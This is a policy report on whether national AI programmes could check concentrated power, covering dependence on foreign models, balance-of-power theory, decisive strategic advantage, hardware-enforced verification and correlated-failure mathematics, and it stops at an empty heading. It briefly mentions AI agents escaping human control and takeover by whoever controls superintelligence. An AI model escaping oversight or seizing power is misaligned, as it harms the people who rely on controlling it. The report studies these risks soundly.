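# National AI systems as a check on concentrated power

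## What a check by other states' AI would require

Sovereign AI usually refers to government-backed efforts to control some part of the artificial intelligence that a country depends on. Projects range from a chatbot in the national language to a national supercomputer. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, counts 67 countries with at least one. Most governments explain these projects by their languages, their economies or their fear of losing access to foreign technology. The projects also bear on an older political concern, the concentration of power. If many states run their own AI, perhaps no single state or company can use it to dominate the others. That hope fails if the national systems share so much, including suppliers, training data and underlying models, that they break down together or the same party controls them.

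It is not obvious what such a check would require, because AI systems built for rival states can start from the same company's models, as cases from 2024 show. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, a government body, had organised a national chatbot, TAIDE. According to Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, one of its aims was to counter Chinese chatbots, which by Chinese law must adhere to "core socialist" values. The team built its TAIDE LX-13B version from Llama 2, a language model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, according to *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), an announcement from NCHC, the state computing centre that helped build TAIDE. In June 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence.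 Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that the researchers had also started from Llama 2. In November, Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) announced a version of Llama 3 for American military planners.

Neither TAIDE nor ChatBIT amounted to a great power's arsenal. Taiwan's TAIDE wrote letters, summaries and translations. The developers of China's ChatBIT used only 100,000 military dialogue records, and did not explain how they measured its performance or say whether anyone had put it into service. The two systems were independent in that nobody outside could switch them off. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Meta called the Chinese army's use unauthorised, but it had little means of stopping it. However, both systems were built on Llama 2, so they may have shared its weaknesses.

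TAIDE and the Chinese army have since turned to different models. TAIDE's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face now includes a chatbot based on Google's Gemma 3, while the Chinese army has turned to domestic models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of army procurement documents in six months of 2025 that asked for tools built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But many of the Chinese models the army seeks, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips, as Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* points out. Two states that stop sharing a model can therefore still depend on the same underlying technology.

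### How a state comes to operate AI

A base model is a general model that a developer trains at large cost on a huge body of text. Others can then build more specialised systems from it. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet, while others publish them as open weights, which anyone may download and run. A state-operated AI system is one that a government or public institution runs for its own purposes, regardless of who built the underlying model.

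The quickest way for a state to get a national AI is to rent one. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, the American company that makes ChatGPT provides governments with versions of its models for public services and, in some cases, data centres on their own soil to run them. OpenAI keeps the weights. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) notes that a partner government can neither inspect nor modify the underlying system. Strong states rent too. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join models from other leading companies on the American defence department's own AI platform.

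A government that wants to hold the weights itself can download a base model and train it further to produce a derivative model. For the second version of Singapore's SEA-LION, the team took a small Llama 3 model, continued its training on text in Southeast Asian languages, and then taught it to follow instructions in those languages. This work can be quick. Taiwan's team had a first TAIDE version of Llama 3 within four days of Meta releasing the model in April 2024. Countries at war have also done this. Ukraine is building a national model on Google's open-weight Gemma, using Google's computers for the first training and local ones for everything after that, according to Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025). CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* found that Russian military developers adapt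 American, French and Chinese open models and run them inside their own closed systems.

The remaining route is to train a model from scratch, without anyone else's weights, as Switzerland did with Apertus and Japan with Fugaku-LLM. This is the most expensive way to reach a given level of ability, and CNAS judges that every national model of this kind lags far behind the frontier models, the most capable at any given time. Countries also switch routes. Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch, then built the second on Llama and the third on Gemma.

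Any model depends on other layers of AI supply. Chips do the arithmetic, and data centres house and power them. Cloud services let users draw on computing power and storage without owning the machines. The model learns from data, and developers use all of these layers to produce a base model. States usually control some layers and depend on foreigners for the rest, a condition that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls "partial sovereignty". The first SEA-LION, for example, had no foreign base model, but its makers trained it on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Fugaku-LLM is a rarer case, since it ran on a Japanese supercomputer with processors from the Japanese company Fujitsu.

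Location is a poor guide to who controls a layer. Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba to keep its options open, which may expose infrastructure on Malaysian soil to both American and Chinese law (Huynh 2026, *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*). Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers to fight in court any order to suspend their services. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that the services are still subject to American jurisdiction. France has gone further and lets French-controlled companies operate clouds on Google and Microsoft technology. This changes who runs the machines and which law applies, but Google and Microsoft still write the software.

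*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes an "N-2 problem": if AI sovereignty means building all of one's own technology, every state except the United States and China depends on one or both of them. These two are the producer states, which host the developers of frontier models. Even they cannot produce everything they need, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute, because AI supply chains cross too many borders.

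### Dependence that a supplier can end, and dependence that nobody can

The three routes leave a state exposed in different ways. A government that rents an AI system can lose it if the supplier, or the government with authority over the supplier, withdraws it. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on an expert workshop held in June 2026, officials had worried about this for years, and the "kill switch" became a common theme in foreign capitals after Washington blocked access to a model from the American company Anthropic that month. Withdrawal can also be partial. Australia's national science agency, which Chavez quotes, said a foreign model could fail its users by becoming too costly, becoming inaccessible, or changing abruptly.

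Open weights largely remove that danger, because Meta cannot call back a file that a ministry has copied to its own machines. But the ministry still depends on a model that carries its maker's flaws and leanings. These can be hard to see, because a chatbot may speak the national language well and still hold assumptions from elsewhere. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, tested a model for traditional Chinese text, separate from TAIDE. When asked for the date of National Day, the model gave 1 October, which is China's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to make things up. Chavez thinks training data from China probably made such errors worse. If he is right, the leaning came from the training data, and a model trained from scratch on the same text could have picked it up too.

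An inherited component also becomes outdated. Taiwan adopted Llama 3 quickly, but the next TAIDE update came ten months later, by which time Meta had released later versions. A deputy director of the state computing centre told Radio Taiwan International that Taiwan could not possibly follow each one (*Taiwan's version of ChatGPT "TAIDE" downloaded over 170,000 times*, 2025). If Meta stopped publishing weights, TAIDE would keep working but slowly fall behind. Access is therefore still partly revocable, because a supplier can withhold its next model even though it cannot take back the last one.

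A state can be dependent in both ways at once. A derivative model that runs in an American company's cloud inherits the flaws of its base model, and its owner can lose access to the servers it runs on.

### Domination abroad and domination at home

The term "concentrated power" covers two dangers that need separate answers. In the first, one state or company gains so much from AI that it can impose its will on other states. A company can harm another state's interests without orders from its own government. OpenAI, for example, set back Britain's plans for sovereign AI when it made its own decision to shelve a large data-centre project there. In the second danger, a ruler uses AI against the people he governs, by watching them more closely or by replacing officials who might have refused an order.

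National AI may make it harder for one state to dominate others while giving each state more power over its own citizens. The reporting that revealed ChatBIT also described a Chinese paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing", where the model processes large amounts of data to help police make decisions. Being able to run an American model without American permission makes China harder to coerce, but the lack of an outside veto does not benefit Chinese citizens.

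A government that frees itself from a foreign supplier also frees itself from whatever limits the supplier placed on use. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, makes the technical part of this argument, that once a developer releases a model, others can modify it for purposes the developer excluded. Suppliers offer foreign citizens only limited protection, though. The first major foreign partner in OpenAI's data-centre programme was the United Arab Emirates, which the monitoring group Freedom House classes as "not free". OpenAI defended such partnerships by saying they can help a government become more liberal. That may be true, but the partner's citizens can't rely on the hope of political change to protect them.

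### Four conditions

Pluralism means that several AI systems exist under separate control. A check is more demanding, because it requires one actor to be able to detect, resist or hinder another's use of power. Sovereign AI programmes mostly aim at neither. Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Participants in the Stanford workshop preferred the term "AI agency", meaning the ability to carry out one's own choices. A country could have all of these abilities without restraining any other actor.

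Four conditions help distinguish a check on power from the mere existence of several national AI systems. This report devised them to sort the evidence; they do not come from the literature on sovereign AI. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They apply most directly to the first danger. For the second, the AI's operator would have to be someone inside the country whom the ruler does not command, such as a court, a parliament or a regional government.

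A state needs separate control of its AI, because the AI cannot resist a power that can turn it off. The test is whether, and for how long, the system would keep running if everyone who supplied a part of it wanted it stopped. ChatBIT passes at the level of the model, while a rented chatbot fails wherever its data centre is. Many systems fall in between, including the clouds, disconnected from their global networks, that American companies sell to foreign armed forces. These should survive a cut-off, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of them are.

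For one state's AI to check another's, it has to be comparably capable at the task through which the first state would restrain the second. A system may be fully independent and still too weak to matter. The Swiss canton of Ticino has adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it beats one of Meta's models at that job, but nobody would expect it to detect a cyberattack by a state with frontier models. The Stanford memo separates uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need the frontier, and notes that national strategies often don't make this distinction. Which uses fall into each group may also be surprising. Russia's army rates its own language technology as early and experimental, yet it gets real battlefield value from image recognition in drones.

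**Failures that do not coincide.** Ten states that each screen for forged evidence or hostile software offer far more protection than one, provided that they do not all miss the same forgery. Systems have correlated failures when they go wrong on the same occasions more often than independent systems would. The extreme case is a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems. How much of a base model's weakness survives further training has to be tested, and cannot be inferred from the common ancestry of TAIDE and ChatBIT. Shared flaws badly weaken detection, because every state has the same blind spot, but they do less harm to resistance to a cut-off, because two flawed models built on the same base can both keep running after its maker withdraws support.

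Each route to national AI tends to fall short on one of these three requirements. A state that rents a model gets capability but gives up control. Training from scratch provides control, but the resulting model is usually much less capable. Adapting open weights looks like the best compromise, with real control and respectable capability, but it leaves many states relying on the same few base models.

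A check also requires operators willing to oppose the dominant power, which no choice of technology can guarantee. An American ally with an excellent model of its own may never use it against American wishes, because it relies on the United States for its defence. Supply deals can also make states reluctant to oppose the supplier's government. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that, because OpenAI for Countries works so closely with the American government, partner states risk binding themselves to American interests in exchange for access. Joint action could make defiance less risky, and some middle powers have discussed a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, separate from both producer states. According to the Stanford memo, this is workable only if they pool their purchasing power, and Washington would probably offer separate deals to individual members if the project started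 to look serious.

States have other ways to press a supplier. The same memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable data and the size of a market, and adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before the supplier finds another source. These are restraints on power, and for some countries they may be stronger than any model the country could train. But they work without national AI, so if a country wins good terms through its minerals, that is not evidence that its AI restrains anyone.

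## Political theory: do rival powers restrain one another?

The belief that independent powers keep one another in check is much older than AI. Political scientists call it the balance of power, although the phrase has several meanings. The version relevant to national AI is a prediction that, when states have no government above them, no single state will come to dominate the rest, because the others will see the danger and act against it. Its best-known modern statement is *Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought the prediction held in every period and region. He later wrote that "hegemony leads to balance", where hegemony means the dominance of one state over others.

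*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) traces balance-of-power theory back to insecurity. With nobody to protect them, states rely on their own power for safety and often expand to gain more. When one state pulls clearly ahead, its growth threatens the independence of the others. They can balance externally, by forming an alliance against it, or internally, by building up their own strength, which for Waltz includes copying the leader's technology and institutions. Strong states and close neighbours have the most reason to do either. Very weak states may hide or "bandwagon", which means joining the stronger side.

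In these terms, a national AI model is internal balancing by imitation, and the "third stack" that some middle powers have discussed would be external balancing. A state may become harder to dominate even if it copies the leader's technology for the sake of its language or economy, provided the copy works without the leader's help. The theory is weakest in assuming that threatened states will recognise the danger in time and commit resources to countering it, instead of leaving that to others.

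### Balances that failed to form

Waltz's theory grew out of the history of modern Europe, where most scholars agree that power stayed roughly balanced. Kaufman and colleagues therefore studied eight other cases, including the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient China and India, the Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They counted a system as dominated when one state had political and military control over most of it, even if some neighbours stayed free. Systems repeatedly became dominated by that standard, so they then asked whether the threatened states had at least tried to prevent it.

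Several theories suggest why such attempts fail. Stopping a hegemon benefits every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. States on the front line may accept a mild form of submission rather than risk annihilation. States often can't tell which power is the real threat, and resisting an established hegemon can help the next one rise. An expanding power can exploit these problems by rewarding rivals that stand aside, or by bribing officials inside them. Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, repeatedly mentions cities that fell through treachery. Copying the leader is also hard, because powerful people within a state usually lose something from the reforms that would strengthen it, and they resist.

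Middle powers that want their own AI face some of the same problems. A "third stack" would also benefit countries that paid nothing towards it. A government that adopts Chinese open models to depend less on the United States may be helping the next dominant power.

Two of the conditions that Kaufman and colleagues associate with hegemony may apply especially to AI. Domination is easier when power is cumulative, so each gain helps win the next, and when rulers acquire better techniques for governing at a distance. AI would make power more cumulative if AI systems sped up work on their own successors. It could also do much of the administrative work that once limited the size of empires. But no ancient conqueror faced an enemy with nuclear weapons, which allow a far weaker state to make conquest ruinous. The ancient cases are therefore poor evidence about who would win a modern contest, though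 they are better evidence that states can see a threat and still fail to combine against it.

Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a blog post by a scholar who had just reviewed four books on the subject, concluded that the stronger versions of the theory were inconsistent with the evidence. A weak version might be defensible if it kept Waltz's mechanisms but separated them from his predictions about how the whole system turns out. For AI, this would mean that other states would probably respond to a dominant power by copying it or combining against it, but might not do enough to restrain it. The outcome would depend heavily on how far ahead the leader already was.

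### A lead too large to balance

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that American dominance after the Cold War would be both lasting and peaceful. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) explained why other states were unlikely to resist it. The United States was about to spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, and it also led in wealth and technology. Earlier contenders for hegemony had been dominant in only one or two kinds of power and had been surrounded by rivals. The United States was an ocean away from its potential challengers, which were close to one another, so any of them that armed heavily would alarm its own neighbours first. Many of the strongest states were also American allies and would have lost the benefits of the alliance by opposing the United States.

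Brooks and Wohlforth found several historical coalitions that had stopped a hegemon from emerging, but none that had toppled one already in place. They also pointed out that most major powers had cut military spending as a share of their economies since 1995, despite much talk of partnerships against Washington. Two decades later, Brooks (2023) still argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that other countries could not match American power by forming alliances or building up their militaries.

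If AI follows the same pattern, other states have to act while the lead is still small. The argument only partly applies to AI, because it requires the leader to be ahead in everything at once. Brooks and Wohlforth noted that in the 1990s the United States spent more than 20 times as much as China on technological development. China now hosts frontier AI developers, so the United States has a serious competitor in at least this field. The argument is more convincing for American allies, because they would be balancing against the country that protects them.

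### How a lead in AI could become decisive

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz accepted that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed, but he questioned what could change international politics that much. Some writers think advanced AI could. They expect that the first state to acquire it will gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a state's ability to get its way through every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

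Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the argument from its proponents' writings. On this argument, once AI systems can do most AI research, human expertise stops limiting the pace of progress, and each generation of AI helps to build a better one. The leader has the best artificial researchers, so its lead grows, and a head start of months could become impossible to close. The leader then uses the same research capacity to develop weapons, which might include defences that stop nuclear missiles or cyberattacks that disable a rival's forces before they can retaliate. It could then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself and shut down their AI programmes for good.

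Proponents include Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. In a line that Amadori and colleagues quote, their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that the only nation with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

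The first step has some support. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that AI already appeared to be speeding up progress in algorithms. It is much harder to show that faster research would bring military supremacy. As Patell and Guest point out, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which is very low for nuclear weapons. Even a defence that stopped 95 of 100 warheads might not be enough, because five would still get through.

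Research may also speed up unevenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, with less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Weapons have to be built and tested, which could give rivals time to notice them and react.

The value of a state's own model depends mainly on whether the leader's advantage in AI compounds. If it does, a model that is a few months behind will eventually be years behind, so it offers no lasting protection. If other states can keep copying the leader's methods after roughly the same delay, a trailing model may stay useful.

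### Spreading AI, or attacking the leader

One response to this danger is to prevent anyone from getting that far ahead. The idea predates AI. In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that all of his country's foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar idea to AI and lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main risks of rapid progress. It recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries.

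A country that supplies something indispensable for AI chips, such as a key part or critical minerals, has leverage even without an AI model of its own. But it would have to be willing to withhold that supply, and democracies that always acted together would do little to restrain one another.

States that are falling behind may not wait for the leader to share. A government that expects to be helpless in five years, but could still do serious damage today, has a reason to act now. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their strategy around this incentive. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction: each great power refrains from seeking AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at one extreme of opinion on how likely such preventive conflict is. At the other extreme they place Burdette and colleagues, who think it improbable.

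The threat of sabotage would restrain rival powers, but a state does not need sovereign AI to make it. It needs the means to disable a data centre and the strength to withstand the response, and few states have both. The threat could also lead to war even if no decisive advantage is possible, because fear of such an advantage would be enough to start one. Rivals may also misjudge who controls the technology. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

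The leader could try to reassure its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest explain why such promises are hard to believe. The penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial once the state has become overwhelmingly powerful. A later president may also have different aims from the one who made the promise. Still, reassurance does not have to be perfect, because rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one against them. The pressure to strike first is greatest for a government that has none of these doubts and believes it can recognise the last moment at which an attack would work.

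### The arms-race objection

National AI programmes could make this rivalry worse. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) argues that once governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they direct its development through approved institutions with security clearances. The cost of chips and data centres also favours large state-backed organisations, often with ties to the defence industry. Military uses then receive most of the money and attention. Other governments do the same and international cooperation shrinks, which creates the hostility each country was preparing for.

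Frazier's evidence includes the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had emphasised shared rules and safety. French officials used much of the Paris summit to promote the French AI company Mistral and attract investment.

A race could also weaken safety directly. Patell and Guest warn that governments afraid of falling behind might develop and deploy AI more recklessly. There is little sign that the newer entrants would be more careful. According to Stanford FSI, cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents that escape human control have not been central to debates about AI sovereignty in most middle powers and emerging economies, where dependence on foreign suppliers seems more urgent.

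The objection applies most strongly to programmes that could compete near the frontier. A translation model for a Swiss canton is unlikely to alarm other countries, but a national system strong enough to restrain a great power would probably alarm it too. Anyone who wants national AI as a check therefore has to accept some risk of a race. Frazier does not ask governments to give up control. The remedy he considers most feasible is for each government to put a share of its military AI budget, perhaps 5%, into an independent domestic fund for uses such as health and education.

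A more radical answer would be to merge the national efforts into a single project. This would end the race between its members, but it would also leave nobody outside with comparable AI. If the project's leaders abused their position, or its model had a hidden flaw, there would be no comparable system to resist them or catch the error. Aarne and Petrie include a joint international project among their options for preserving a balance of power, and they suggest technical checks to verify that no frontier development is happening elsewhere. Members would then have to rely on rules and votes inside the project.

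The disagreement is about how states with their own AI would behave. People who fear a race assume that governments cannot compete without neglecting safety, while those who fear a single project assume that states outside it would use their AI to restrain its leaders. Those states might only try to overtake the project instead.

### Balances enforced by hardware

Aarne and Petrie describe a way to keep rival powers evenly matched without relying entirely on their goodwill. Each advanced AI chip would come with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. States could use it to cap the computing power used to train a model. But algorithms would still improve, and a state with more computing power overall could run more AI systems as researchers to improve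 them faster.

Under another of Aarne and Petrie's proposals, a state that trained a leading model would have to give other states permanent access to a copy, which they would run on their own chips. The hardware would let them use the model in private but stop them from extracting the weights or removing its safeguards. Making the chips themselves enforce the handover would be difficult. They would have to block the developer from using a model until the other states had received it, which probably requires a trusted third party to hold the model in escrow. Aarne and Petrie think political pressure is more likely to enforce sharing, perhaps with the recipients paying a market price.

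Irrevocable sharing would give states secure access to a frontier model, which they struggle to get by renting a model, adapting one or training one from scratch. However, every participant would run the same model with the same flaws, and recipients could find those flaws hard to detect or repair because the weights are sealed. Each new model would also require another handover.

A mutual veto works by making every side vulnerable. In its simplest form, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding digital licences that the chips need to run. A narrower version would cover only frontier training runs or large new deployments, but it would be harder to build. The veto is meant to give lagging states leverage to make the leader slow down or share, and Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use it regularly. It would give each bloc a kill switch over the others'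 AI, although most sovereign AI programmes try to escape foreign kill switches.

Leading states would prefer to promise less, and could offer what Aarne and Petrie call sovereignty guarantees, such as a commitment not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents. Lagging states have good reason to refuse, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, they might be too far behind to have much left to bargain with. They would do better to demand a real balance while they still have military and economic leverage.

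All of this depends on rivals trusting the chips. The rivals could design the security components together, or fit each device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have it lock whenever the processors' outputs differ. International inspectors would have to watch the factories, track the chips and test random samples. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices at the sampling stage, so Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of inspection. States would also have to register powerful chips that lacked the new processor, so that nobody could hide a large data centre of them.

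Binding rules are also dangerous because a state that secretly learned to defeat the restrictions on its own chips could block any change to the rules and become the only power free of them. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, since the other side could abandon it as soon as it detected cheating. But verification alone cannot force a state to share its model or accept a veto.

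Aarne and Petrie also used a simple model to examine whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement. If both comply, the existing balance lasts and they avoid catastrophe. If one defects, the race resumes, with some risk of a catastrophe that harms both. They find that if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance and the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement.

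The result depends on how much a state values winning. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, the existing balance 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −1. Defecting is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.91, which is less than the 1 a state gets by complying. If winning is worth 2, defecting is worth 1.25 and the agreement fails. A government that expected AI to bring permanent dominance might well value winning that highly. The guarantees therefore depend on the leading state fearing catastrophe enough to give up a large advantage while it still has one.

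## Formal models: how shared parts reduce the protection of numbers

Several states may run their own AI and want to restrain a dominant power, but how well they protect one another depends partly on how often their systems fail together. Mathematicians and economists have studied the same problem in juries and hiring. They did not have rival states in mind, so only some of their results carry over.

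### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for safety in numbers in 1785. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) lists its four assumptions: a jury chooses between two answers by simple majority, each juror is right more than half the time, all jurors are equally likely to be right, and they vote independently, so one juror's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a jury with an odd number of members is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

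Suppose several states use AI to judge whether a document is forged, and each system is right 80% of the time. If the systems are independent, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven 98.8%. If they are identical, the majority is right 80% of the time however many there are. Between these cases, the result depends on the correlation of their errors, which is 0 for independent systems and 1 for systems that always err together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading advice, gives a simple model in which the accuracy of a three-member majority falls as this correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.5, the three forgery detectors would be right 81.6% of the time, losing about five-sixths of the accuracy gained by voting.

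Real voters share information and prejudices, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". But Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, proved that both of Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a certain ceiling. Kaniovski explains that this ceiling falls as the jury grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that in very large groups a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer, provided that voters' average tendency to err together shrinks as the group grows.

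That condition is plausible for millions of citizens who each listen to a few friends. It is much less plausible for national AI systems if most newcomers adapt one of the same few base models, because the average correlation then stays about the same. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem is more modest than Condorcet's. Under their assumptions, large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong.

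### The effective number of systems

Statisticians express the loss from correlation as an effective number, which is how many independent systems would give an equally reliable average. For n systems in which every pair has the same correlation r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula follows from how averaging works. Variance is a standard measure of random error, and the average of n independent measurements has 1/n of the variance of a single measurement. When errors are correlated, part of the error is common to all the measurements, and averaging can't remove it.

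Ten systems with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred such systems are worth only 1.98. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly concludes that the error rate of combined models settles above zero no matter how many models are added. Reducing the correlation does far more than adding systems. Ten systems with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 5.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula to estimate that nine AI models serving as judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

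The ceiling of 1/r depends on every pair of systems being equally correlated, which is unlikely for national AI. For example, ten states might use five derivatives of one base model and five of another. If systems in the same family make identical errors and the two families err independently, the ten are worth two independent systems. Adding an eleventh system derived from either base model would make a simple average slightly less reliable, because it would give one family extra weight. Adding an independent system of similar accuracy would raise the effective number to about 2.4, or to 3 if each family had one vote. A state that trains its own model from scratch may therefore do more for its neighbours' safety than one that adapts a popular model, if its model is accurate enough and has not learned the same errors from the same data.

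### Failures with a common cause

The effective number describes the reliability of an average, but states do not usually vote on whether a document is forged. If one state detects the forgery, it can warn the others. Protection then depends on how often all of the systems fail at once, and a small shared weakness can greatly increase that rate.

Suppose five states each run a system that misses 10% of forgeries. If the systems are independent, all five miss the same forgery with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 forgeries. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's misses come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a common base model, that makes all five fail together. They then all miss about 1% of forgeries, a thousand times as many. Adding five more systems would reduce the rate to one in ten billion if all ten were independent, but would leave it at about one in 100 if they all shared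 the flaw.

The correlation between any two of the five flawed systems is only about 0.09, and their effective number is 3.7. Someone who looked only at those figures would conclude that the systems were fairly diverse.

Correlations between pairs can also mislead because, as Kaniovski points out, they do not determine how a whole group behaves. Suppose three systems each miss half of all forgeries. If they are fully independent, all three miss one forgery in eight. But if the first two are independent and the third misses a forgery exactly when they agree, whether both catch it or both miss it, all three miss one forgery in four, even though every pair is still uncorrelated. Researchers therefore have to test a whole group of national systems on the same cases to find out how often they would fail together.

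Gaps in training data are a likely common cause. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how often several models all misclassify the same case. They distinguish errors caused by random choices during training from errors caused by the data. Retraining with new random choices can fix the first kind, but if the data has no examples of a rare group, every model trained on it may fail on that group. If one model gets a case wrong with probability q, then t models trained on separate, independent datasets all get it wrong with probability q to the power t, but this need not hold for models that share a dataset.

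Suppose a certain type of forgery makes up one in every 1,000 documents. If five states share one dataset of 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them has an example. If each state collects its own 1,000 documents, that chance falls to 0.7%. The states could also get it down to 0.7% by pooling their documents into one shared dataset of 5,000.

Having many independent systems is a disadvantage when a single failure is enough to cause harm. Suppose any of five national systems could start a conflict by raising a false alarm, and each raises one in 10% of crises. If the systems are independent, at least one raises a false alarm in 41% of crises. If they are identical, they all raise it in the same 10%. Independence does help when one success is enough to protect everyone, as with detecting forgeries.

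### Why each state may still choose the shared system

Governments may not build independent systems, even though such systems are valuable. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed why rational decision-makers may all choose the same system even when they would be better off with different ones.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

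Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people on average if both relied on their own evaluators. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. A firm that hires second therefore gains from using an independent ranking. The second condition is that a firm does better when the firm hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are left. Each firm ignores the harm it does to the other by using the algorithm.

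The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates whose quality lies between 0 and 1, firms that all use the algorithm hire people with an average quality of about 0.551, compared with 0.552 if they all use human evaluators. In another example the loss is about 4%. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, the effect disappears. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed, in a more general version of the model, that when firms choose freely, the total quality of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total.

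That limit holds only if each source of advice is more likely than not to rank the better of any two candidates first. If advice is systematically biased, the possible losses grow with the bias, and they are unbounded only if the bias can be arbitrarily severe. This exception matters for national AI because a base model can lean consistently in one direction. In a small example, Academia Sinica's model gave China's National Day in answer to a question in Taiwan's script, an error that more users would repeat rather than correct.

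A government faces a choice like the firms' when it decides whether to adapt a leading open model or train its own weaker one. The leading model serves its ministries better, and the government has little reason to consider that other countries lose an independent second opinion. But the hiring result depends on firms competing for the same candidates, and states do not compete to detect a forgery. A closer parallel would be allied intelligence agencies that divide up suspicious cases, each taking the most alarming one that no other agency has taken. If they all use the same ranking, they may never investigate a serious threat that it places near the bottom.

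### How few suppliers could disable every system

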